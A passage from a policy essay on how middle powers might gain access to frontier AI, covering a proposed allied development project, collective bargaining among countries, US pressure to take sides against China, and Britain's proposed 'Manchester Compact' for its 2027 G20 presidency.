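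Belfield's preferred design avoids this conflict by putting the United States in charge. Allied governments and companies would share the cost of one large project, as several allies did with the F-35 fighter. They would begin with a pilot and invest more if it worked. The United States would get money, energy, skilled people and a more secure supply of chips. Belfield considered this safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a purely private or national project. He also considered it the least feasible of the three, and the American government's conduct in 2026 makes it look even less feasible.

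If the United States refused, its allies could threaten to build their own project. Belfield called this a "second-best alternative" whose main use might be to persuade Washington to include them. At the time, the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Costs have since risen, and that sum would now pay for about a fifth of Leicht's project, so the threat has become less credible.

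Neither version of the project would do much for Kenya or Bolivia. In the F-35 programme, countries that paid more got more of the technology and got it earlier. Poorer countries would need a separate promise, such as reserved places for their testers, but they could not insist on one unless they had a share in the project. A new frontier developer could also increase the pressure to release models quickly, unless its owners agreed to put safety ahead of catching up.

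### Bargaining as a group and Britain's G20 presidency

Countries can also bargain together without building anything. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that previous cyber crises show middle powers are stronger when they act together. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and calls for Britain to help.

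A group of countries could make itself easier for developers to work with, as well as putting pressure on them. If ten governments each want to test a model, they have to negotiate ten sets of security rules, and the company has to supervise ten teams. If they shared one secure testing centre and one contract, the company would save time and have fewer sites to oversee. African or Latin American governments that could not each afford such a centre might be able to afford one together.

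Groups are hard to hold together, though. If ten countries agreed to accept access only if all of them got it, Washington could offer early access to the most important one. That country would gain immediately, and the other nine would have less bargaining power. Groups also leave countries out, as the G7's idea of exempting a few trusted partners would have done.

The US has also considered making countries choose between working with it and working with China on AI. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report on a draft US letter telling dozens of countries that they could not join an American-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which condemned the plan. A country that joined China's new organisation because nobody else had invited it could lose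 its chance of American access later.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that international agreement will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, because private companies hold the information about what models can do, the great powers are rivals, and international institutions can't enforce rules. On this view, countries should use the time before a crisis to prepare. Latin American governments could, for example, agree now on who would receive a warning from Britain and who would pass it on to banks and power companies.

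Britain hopes for an agreement sooner. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had promised to resist attempts to rein in AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four aims:

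- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a better forum than the Network for countries that have been absent so far. Its members include India, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa, China and the African Union. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

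The G20 can adopt a text over American objections. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other members issued a declaration anyway. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, published by the South African institute SAIIA, treats this as a sign that poorer countries are assertive and that consensus in the G20 is fragile. Without the United States, an AI agreement would be much less useful than a declaration on climate or debt, because it would not bind the government that can switch off most frontier models.

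Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may make it easier to work with Washington, but it also means Britain will ask other countries to accept independent checks on developers while its own institute still relies on developers' consent.

Burnham has offered to open the UK institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. Britain can keep this promise with training, software and joint tests of open-weight models, but it can't offer access to closed American models. This help would partly make up for India's and Brazil's absence from the Network. The compact's third aim could benefit more countries if the G20 defined "independent experts" to include teams from countries without a frontier developer. India, Brazil and the African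 Union can ask for this definition once the institute publishes its proposed standards, which are due before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
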